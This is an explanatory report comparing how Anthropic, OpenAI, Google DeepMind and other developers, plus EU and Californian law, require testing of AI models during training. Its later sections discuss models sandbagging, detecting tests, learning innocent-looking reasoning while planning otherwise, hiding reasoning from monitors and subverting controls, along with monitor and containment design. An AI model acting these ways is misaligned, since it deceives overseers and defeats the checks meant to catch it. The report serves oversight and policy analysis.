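When it released version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four lapses. It had finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, though it was unclear whether an update was required. Its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the 6× buffer. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

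The three days hardly matter, especially since staff used them to improve elicitation. The weak elicitation is more serious because, by Davidson and colleagues' estimates, leaving out step-by-step reasoning could by itself have used up the whole buffer. Anthropic thought that the risk of a substantial shortfall was low and that all four lapses posed minimal risk to the safety of its models.

Anthropic's remedy was to track elicitation gaps better and relax the rules it had broken. Relaxing the rules is defensible because a rushed test can give false reassurance, but it also meant that a model could go longer without a full test just as models were improving faster.

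In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

### Reports instead of tests

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic treats these as public goals, not hard commitments. The new version also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them.

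Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest. Its section "Scope and Timing" sets out three occasions on which Anthropic must publish an analysis:

- *Every three to six months*, a Risk Report covers all publicly released models. It also covers models in internal use if Anthropic has determined that they could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.
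- *On public release*, Anthropic analyses a model separately if it is significantly more capable than all those whose risks the company has already analysed in public.
- *During internal use*, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond any it has analysed in public.

The policy no longer requires tests during training or when compute reaches a set amount. In the earlier example of a 100-day run, version 1.0 would have required tests on days 25 and 100. Under version 3.4, the separate duties begin only when somebody uses the model. If staff start using it on day 100, and Anthropic concludes on day 110 that it poses much greater risks, the analysis is due by day 140. The policy sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion.

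The trigger for internal use also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. If a model learned during training to help build one, that ability alone would not require a separate analysis from Anthropic until release, although someone who stole the weights could use it immediately. The company does promise to maintain its existing protections in the meantime, including security controls.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking has no separate threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats, but acknowledges the argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough.

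In practice, Anthropic still monitors models while it trains them. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* has sections on monitoring and sandboxing during training and on a review before internal deployment. Describing a safeguard there creates a mild obligation: Anthropic must either follow the description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. For example, it could drop a mid-training check and tell the public months later.

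The August report covered models as of 15 July and came out on 14 August, at the end of the 30 days that the policy allows. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the report's main news, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Two more internal models, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was too late for the August report, and the next one is due by mid-February 2027. Unless another trigger applies, the public could wait about five months after Model 3 finished training for Anthropic to publish an analysis of it.

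Anthropic also disclosed a failure in the August report. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low". The gap affected the protection of models already in use, not testing during training, but it shows that a safeguard described in a policy can still fail.

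### A threshold measured as a speed

The threshold for automated research differs from the others because one way of meeting it depends on how fast models are improving. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider it met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

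1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at double the baseline rate. The baseline is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.
2. Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
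3. If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Growth compounds, so a rate *k* times as fast as the baseline of 9-fold a year multiplies effective compute by 9^*k* each year. Twice the baseline rate therefore means 81-fold annual growth. Eighteen-fold growth, which is twice the usual multiple, corresponds to a *k* of only about 1.3.

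If AI speeds up only the algorithms, the bar is higher than it sounds, because the company would need three years of algorithmic progress in one. Compute still triples, so algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold (81 / 3) in a year instead of threefold, which equals three years of improvement at the usual rate (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic cautions that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

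A six-month reporting cycle is long if effective compute grows 81-fold a year, because compute would then grow ninefold between reports, compared with threefold at the normal pace.

The July 2026 revision settled how to treat AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have limited growth in effective compute to threefold a year without AI, and AI research brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, since two threefold increases make a ninefold increase. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because overall progress would be no faster than before and might not accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of a runaway process, but less sense as a test of whether people can still follow the research, since AI would be doing just as much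 of it.

The policy does not limit the rate of growth once it reaches the threshold. Instead, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, systematically assess alignment, and look for weaknesses in its safeguards more effectively than outside bug hunters do. It must also obtain an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold.

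### Has Anthropic crossed it?

In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR checked this against an unredacted copy of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that by METR's calculation the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

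With a baseline of ninefold growth a year, a factor of 1.97 means 76-fold growth and a factor of 2 means 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. METR estimated the factor at 1.9 from benchmark scores since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which on the same baseline means growth of 27-fold to about 470-fold. The policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic has to be that the factor has reached 2, so careful people can disagree about whether the same data show that it has. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, in which she read the evidence as showing that it had.

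The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

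On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an acceleration that it expects but has not yet observed.

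Acting on a forecast is sensible here because an acceleration appears in benchmarks only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The drawback is that Anthropic redacted its forecasts and has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much faster it expects progress to become.

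Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that the company had activated part of its policy. Anthropic had already launched its planned security research projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed its goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards in October, almost three months early. For that goal, Anthropic compared its automated system with bug bounties for its biological-weapons filters, so the result may not carry over to other safeguards.

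### The dropped promise to pause

Under versions 1 and 2, a model past this threshold would have required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards or stop training, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 makes the duty to stop depend on them. Anthropic must delay development in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" means past the automated-research threshold.
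- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their safety and delay until it does.

Neither situation applies when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic has kept its freedom to continue in this case, which is probably the most dangerous one. The policy also demands clear or strong evidence, which is hard to get because companies keep their best models secret, so Anthropic is free to continue in more cases. Anthropic concedes that it often will not know enough to tell whether either situation applies.

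Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

How strong this argument is depends on how much a lone pause would worsen what other companies do. Suppose Anthropic's models add a 1% chance of catastrophe in some year and a rival's add 2%. If Anthropic pauses, the total falls from about 3% to 2%. The pause makes the world less safe only if losing Anthropic's research and influence pushes the rival's risk above 3%. That could happen if Anthropic fell behind for a year or two. It is much less plausible for a six-week pause to repair security, but version 3 removed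 the duty to make either kind of pause.

News coverage in February 2026 treated the change as a retreat. Semafor reported that Anthropic was easing its safety restrictions to avoid slowing development, and Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. In November, the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, Techkoll reported.

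Anthropic replies that it can still stop whenever it chooses. Version 3.1 made this explicit, and the company says it would strongly consider a pause even where the policy doesn't require one. It has since voluntarily held back models and delayed pretraining. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out he was wrong, or why he would then stop. The old policy at least partly answered this by naming the condition for stopping in advance and scheduling tests that might detect it.

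Competition is a poor reason to drop the scheduled tests, even if it may justify dropping a promise to pause unilaterally. If testers worked on saved checkpoints, a test at every fourfold increase in compute would take staff time and some chips but barely reduce Anthropic's lead. Anthropic could restore the testing requirement without promising to pause.

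## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers require during training?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also started with fixed testing intervals and later removed them. In 2026 OpenAI began introducing a requirement that senior staff approve a written safety argument before an RL run may continue.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In its 2023 draft Preparedness Framework, OpenAI graded models low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk. Testers scored each model before and after the company added safeguards, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored high with safeguards in place, and would not further develop one that still scored critical. The post describes this as better than having no policy, but expresses hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness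 Framework*, the newsletter writer thezvi liked the separate thresholds for deployment and further training.

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI also no longer scores models with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. A model trained to refuse hacking questions may score low on a hacking test, but this only shows that the refusals worked on that test. OpenAI now measures ability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and assesses each safeguard separately.

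The duties depend on the category of risk:

| Category | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Strong security | The same |

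OpenAI's policy requires strong security for a High model while it is still in development, though short summaries often link High to deployment and Critical to development. The requirement is sensible because the main danger from an unreleased High model is theft.

However, OpenAI's framework lists example safeguards and required security practices only for High models, so outsiders cannot tell from it what would end a halt at the Critical level. In 2025 the company had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

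### Does a testing interval survive?

The 2025 framework sets no fixed testing interval, whereas the 2023 draft would have required four tests in the earlier example of a 100-day run. OpenAI must now test the model before deployment, but it tests an earlier checkpoint only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development.

This makes testing depend on forecasts, although the main reason to test an unfinished model is that forecasts may be wrong. If staff expect a model to stay harmless until release, the framework does not require them to test it during training.

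OpenAI moved away from a rule based on doublings of compute because the rule could miss large gains. Advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It therefore built automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and set scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Experts can then investigate further with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies. The automated tests need few enough resources to run on many checkpoints, but the framework requires them only before deployment.

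OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes or distills from one below High, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This is reasonable for a small update but riskier for a long RL run, which can add a great deal of ability that staff may not notice until they test for it.

If a model might underperform on purpose, the framework requires OpenAI either to find a way to elicit its real ability or to use a cautious upper estimate. For a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, a cautious estimate would be higher than the measured score.

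### Speed, rivals and the final decision

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a threshold for automated research that depends partly on speed. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. That pace, about four weeks per generation, would have to last several months.

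OpenAI calls the second condition a lagging indicator, and effective compute could grow a great deal before it is met. If effective compute grew ninefold in 2024, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, then at five times that pace it would grow about 16-fold in three months (9^1.25), before OpenAI could be sure that the acceleration would last. Anthropic's threshold would be reached much sooner, because it is set at twice the baseline rate and a forecast is enough to meet it. OpenAI can act earlier if it recognises a superhuman research scientist, but it gives no test score for that condition.

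OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if it confirms that another company has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other company. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's current policy, under which the duty to stop does not apply when a careless competitor is close behind.

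Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but it cannot itself stop the development of a model it judges too dangerous. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and can do so without the group's participation. A safety committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

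### The revision that has not appeared

In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. It was also building safeguards earlier in development and applying tougher ones when it scaled up later training.

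OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by late November. By then it had placed several models at Critical, though it had expected to publish the update first. It may have set a Critical standard in internal documents, but the published framework doesn't contain one, so the public cannot check whether the company met the condition for continuing development.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company handles its duties under Californian and European law. It allows risk assessment at any point in a model's life, including development, but sets no schedule for it. It mainly covers models in external use, and it covers internal models only in some cases where they might get around human oversight.

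### Safety cases for RL training

In its newest training guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is safe enough. The guidelines do not cover pretraining or, according to The Indian Express, internal or external deployment.

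The documentation must first explain how the team will avoid training the model to misbehave. Staff use AI agents to help check the training tasks, and they study earlier runs. They adjust the automatic graders so that a model loses reward for exploiting a faulty task. The graders also should not have access to the model's written reasoning. If a grader rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model could learn to write it while planning something else, and staff would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

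The team must also measure alignment during the run and track how often the model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI recommends blocking thresholds for this, presumably levels at which the run must stop. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model usually detects that it is being tested.

The other two technical parts are containment and monitoring. Containment should keep the model from affecting anything outside its training environment, even if it tries to. Monitoring should detect harmful actions in time for someone to stop them, and leave records that investigators can trust. OpenAI proposes to do a safety analysis and then use checkpoints from frontier runs to look for weaknesses in the containment.

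thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, describes the required dissenting reports as pre-mortems, an exercise in which people assume that a project has failed and work out why. The vetoes held by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist are a stronger check than the Preparedness Framework offers, because there the safety experts can only advise.

Three vetoes help most if the reviewers can notice different problems. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is about 94% (1 − 0.4³). If all three rely on the same document and it obscures the flaw equally for each of them, the chance could be as low as 60%. A good dissenting report gives them evidence that the training team did not choose. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that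 one level of management does not hold all the veto power.

### The automatic pause

The automatic pause after an unacknowledged alert matters most at night or when hundreds of agents are working at once, because harm could spread before anyone reads the message. Yudkowsky's improvements counter worked on the same principle.

OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, meaning that they catch nearly all harmful actions, but such monitors usually flag many harmless ones too. If the agents in a run take 10 million harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff receive 100 false alarms a day. They may start to acknowledge alerts without investigating them, which would satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose. OpenAI therefore needs enough staff to investigate the alerts, and it should track what they do after acknowledging one.

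The guidelines also cover rolling a model back to an earlier state, finding the cause of an incident and telling the public about it. thezvi wants OpenAI to record an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard blocks it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is still evidence of how the model would behave if the safeguard failed.

### Do these documents deserve to be called safety cases?

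Engineers in other industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea can reasonably be applied to training too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development.

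Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, which the company describes as complementing its safety cases, gives an idea of the structure. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

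The claims depend on one another. If the fourth is false, the evidence for the second and third is much weaker, because a model that hides its reasoning might pass the tests and misbehave in internal use without anyone noticing. A good safety case would show this dependence, which a list of test results would not.

Other parts of the method are harder to apply. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) draws on his doctoral work among safety-assurance researchers at the University of York. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They overlook risks they should have dealt with if the boundary is too narrow, and have to answer for things they cannot control if it is too wide. They then state the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually consider harm from its intended use rather than from deliberate attacks.

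Each of these steps is harder to apply to an RL run. The boundary has to include the containment as well as the model, yet the Hugging Face break-in harmed a company outside any boundary OpenAI controlled. The operating conditions are hard to state if the model searches for ways to change them. The usual focus on intended use leaves out theft, one of the main reasons to worry about unreleased models. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems about how intelligent agents work.

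Safety is also harder to argue for during training because the model keeps changing, whereas an aircraft maker can assess a fixed design. A safety case for an RL run has to cover every version of the model that will exist before the next review, so it needs a limit on how far the model may change. METR's template for company policies includes such a limit, because it requires the safety case to specify how much more training is safe. The accounts of OpenAI's guidelines by thezvi and The Indian Express mention no such limit, nor any fixed amount of training after which the team must write a new case.

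A safety case can also miss a danger that nobody thought of. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can show that its safeguards are sufficient by addressing every plausible *known* way a model could cause severe harm. thezvi has a similar worry about the RL guidelines, where a team lists the risks and then argues against each. Pachocki expects new abilities that nobody can foresee, and an argument built from a list would not cover them.

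OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that the complexity that emerges at each new capability level makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. thezvi would welcome full compliance but thinks that even this would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. For now, "structured risk review" would be a more accurate name than "safety case". The reviews would come much closer to safety cases if each one set a limit on further training and someone outside the company had to accept the argument.

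### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages in a model's life. In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model inside isolated environments. In the second stage, its employees use the model for practical work, and in the third, OpenAI makes it available to people outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

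During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on containment and monitoring. It believes frontier training should currently take place without live internet access. As a model gains broader access, its alignment and the controls on the surrounding systems matter more, so the reviews have to check whether the protections suit the access it will get next.

These are gates on access to a model, and they do not limit how capable it becomes. The whole of training falls within the research stage, so a model could go from below High to Critical without reaching a stage review. OpenAI's other rules have to cover that growth, and their coverage is uneven:

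| Phase | OpenAI's main rule | What can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Test a checkpoint if forecasts suggest severe risk during development | Reaching Critical without adequate safeguards |
| RL training | Write and approve safety documentation before the run continues | A senior reviewer's veto, or an alert that nobody acknowledges |
| Start of practical internal use | Pass a stage review | An unsatisfactory review |
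| External release | Pass a stage review and test against the High and Critical thresholds | Inadequate safeguards |

Pretraining has the weakest protection, because the rule for it begins with a forecast. Pretraining creates much of a model's latent ability, and a thief could add the later training, so a half-trained model still needs protection even though it takes few actions of its own.

It is also unclear how independent the stage reviews are. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, with oversight from the board committee, which leaves open whether the group reviews every model. The company says its new requirements slow releases, but it has not published the standard a model must meet to pass.

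### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* included the sixfold compute interval, the three-month rule and the 6× buffer. The second edition, from February 2025, replaced these figures with a promise to test the company's most powerful models regularly. The company also promised to test any model that might represent an exceptional jump in capability and, where appropriate, to assess the risks before and during training.

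The framework calls its danger levels critical capability levels. For each one, Google DeepMind designs early-warning tests with an alert threshold, a score at which the model might reach the danger level before the next round of tests. The threshold therefore depends on the pace of progress. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at a hacking score of 70, gains 10 points every three months and is tested at the same interval, the alert threshold should be no higher than 60, because a model that scores 60 today could reach 70 by the next test. If progress doubles to 20 points every three months, Google DeepMind must lower the threshold to 50 or test every six weeks.

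Google DeepMind reserves the right to make either adjustment if progress makes its safety buffer too small. In principle this is better than a permanent sixfold interval, which stays the same however long a test lasts or however quickly a particular skill is growing. But outsiders could check the old figures. The company now gives neither an interval nor the size of the buffer, so they cannot tell whether an alert would come early enough.

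When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies in 2025, quotes a requirement that corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council approve the plan. The plan can put deployment or further development on hold, but a hold is not automatic. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for the first cybersecurity level, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

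The third edition, from September 2025, extended Google DeepMind's safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its advanced levels for automated AI research. The company already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a relevant danger level. Like OpenAI's stage reviews, these reviews control the use of a model, not its training.

### Other developers

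An early edition of METR's comparison of safety policies covered three companies and found that their policies typically provided for testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. Policies that other companies published later vary much more in how precisely they specify when to test. The table below covers Naver's and Magic's policies from 2024 and those that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI published in 2025. Any of these may have changed since.

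| Developer | When it tests | What it tests | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold increase in performance | Risk of losing control of the system | Limits or withholds deployment until guardrails are ready |
| Microsoft | During and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months | Benchmarks first, then deeper tests of models that stand out | Pauses development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough |
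| Amazon | During training, before deployment and before major updates | Dangerous capabilities, with automated and expert tests | Does not deploy without appropriate safeguards |
| Meta | When a model in development exceeds expectations or shows abilities that a threat scenario requires | Whether the model makes that scenario possible | Stops development at its critical level; withholds release at high |
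| Magic | When a finished run scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark | Dangerous capabilities | Halts further development if the tests are not ready |
| xAI | No stated timing rule for unfinished models | Dangerous knowledge and deceptive behaviour | Adds safeguards before deployment |

Only Naver ties its tests to a fixed multiple of growth. Amazon promises tests during training but gives no number, so a single early test might satisfy the rule. Meta's rule resembles Google DeepMind's watch for exceptional jumps, and both have the weakness that full tests begin only after staff notice unusual progress.

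Microsoft's rule is the most useful of these for an unfinished model because it requires a test during pretraining and allows for a pause. The six-month limit between tests is meant to catch later improvements from fine-tuning and tools, but it is long for that purpose. At the earlier growth rates of 15× to 300× a year, effective compute would grow 4× to 17× in six months, so a model could pass through one or two of Anthropic's old fourfold intervals between Microsoft's tests.

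## What does the law require before release?

Developers are largely free to decide when to test an unfinished model, under both company policies and the law. The closest thing to a legal duty to test during training is the European Union's requirement that developers assess the risks that come from a model's development. But it is disputed how far EU law applies before a model is in use, and the code that explains how to comply lets developers choose their own test dates. California requires large developers to follow their published policies, but doesn't specify when those policies must require a test.

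### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of it.

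The developer must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, sets a deadline of two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Developers book chips well before a large run, so they usually know in advance whether the model will meet the threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell them to estimate the total compute before the run starts, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. The notice must explain how the developer reached its estimate, but it doesn't have to include test results unless the developer argues that its model is an exception.

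In the guidelines, the Commission also says the other duties begin with the large pretraining run, which it treats as the start of a model's lifecycle. In its view, the developer must assess risk continuously from then on, so one that tests nothing until release is breaking the law. The developer can combine ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

However, Article 2(8) states that the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Apollo Research interprets this as excluding pretraining and later training until someone deploys the model. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, likewise concludes that the Act covers only models placed on the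 EU market.

The notification rule gives the Commission's reading some support, because making developers report a threshold they expect to cross would have little point if the Act had no force during training. But the rule only requires developers to report a training run, not to test the model. One way to reconcile the provisions is to read them as requiring a developer to have dealt with the risks of development by the time it releases the model. A single assessment shortly before release might then satisfy the Act, but it would come too late to prevent a theft during training. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

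The Act probably does apply to some internal use. A developer that builds a model into a system for its own staff may have placed the model on the market in the legal sense. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for purely internal processes, but models with systemic risk don't qualify for it. Apollo Research argues that internal deployment can make the Act apply. A company could still claim the separate exemption for models it develops and uses solely for scientific research, and some companies use their newest models mainly for research.

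These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer that fails to notify. A recall applies only to a model already on the market, so it cannot stop a dangerous model still in training. A demand for information or access could reveal the danger sooner, if officials knew to ask.

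### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to show developers how to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that signing is voluntary and that following the Code is an adequate way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, Meta refused to sign, so it must demonstrate compliance another way.

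The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests "at appropriate trigger points", which can be dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development or changes in who can use the model. Developers choose their own trigger points and must justify them in a written framework, which they share with the Commission's AI Office.

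A developer could adopt Anthropic's old rule of testing at every fourfold increase in compute. It could also name the end of pretraining as its only trigger point before release. The AI Office might object that one test in a run of several months is not "appropriate", but the Code sets no minimum. The office would also need enough skilled staff to make that case. In 2025, the chairs who led the chapter's drafting wanted the office's safety unit expanded to 100 people.

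Under the Code's quality standards, testers in a full assessment must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would. They must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and outside evaluators normally have to take part. These standards don't apply to the lighter tests, which can be automatic, so a developer could run a weak test partway through training, find nothing and continue.

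If a lighter test finds something, the developer may have to assess the model more thoroughly or start a full assessment. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. In the earlier example of a 100-day run, testers who began on day 50 would finish around day 78, when the live model would have received 56% more training than the copy they tested.

The Code deals with this delay by requiring a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for weak elicitation. But it sets no size for the margin, so a developer can satisfy the wording with one that is too small.

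The most demanding rule is Measure 4.2, under which developers will "only proceed with the development" of a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. They must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. In effect, the rule makes continued training conditional on acceptable risk. It is stricter than Anthropic's current policy because it makes no exception for a developer whose competitors are careless. However, the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its own model meets them.

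The Code's security requirements are stricter. Signatories must protect unreleased weights throughout a model's life, for instance by encrypting them and keeping a register of every copy. At a minimum, they must plan for attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They can phase in the protections as the model becomes more capable.

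### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first US law on frontier AI safety. The state legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut a model down before they began training it.

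California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model, so a developer can fall under the law before training is finished. The main duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

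A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not tie a review to any earlier decision, and this one can come after training ends.

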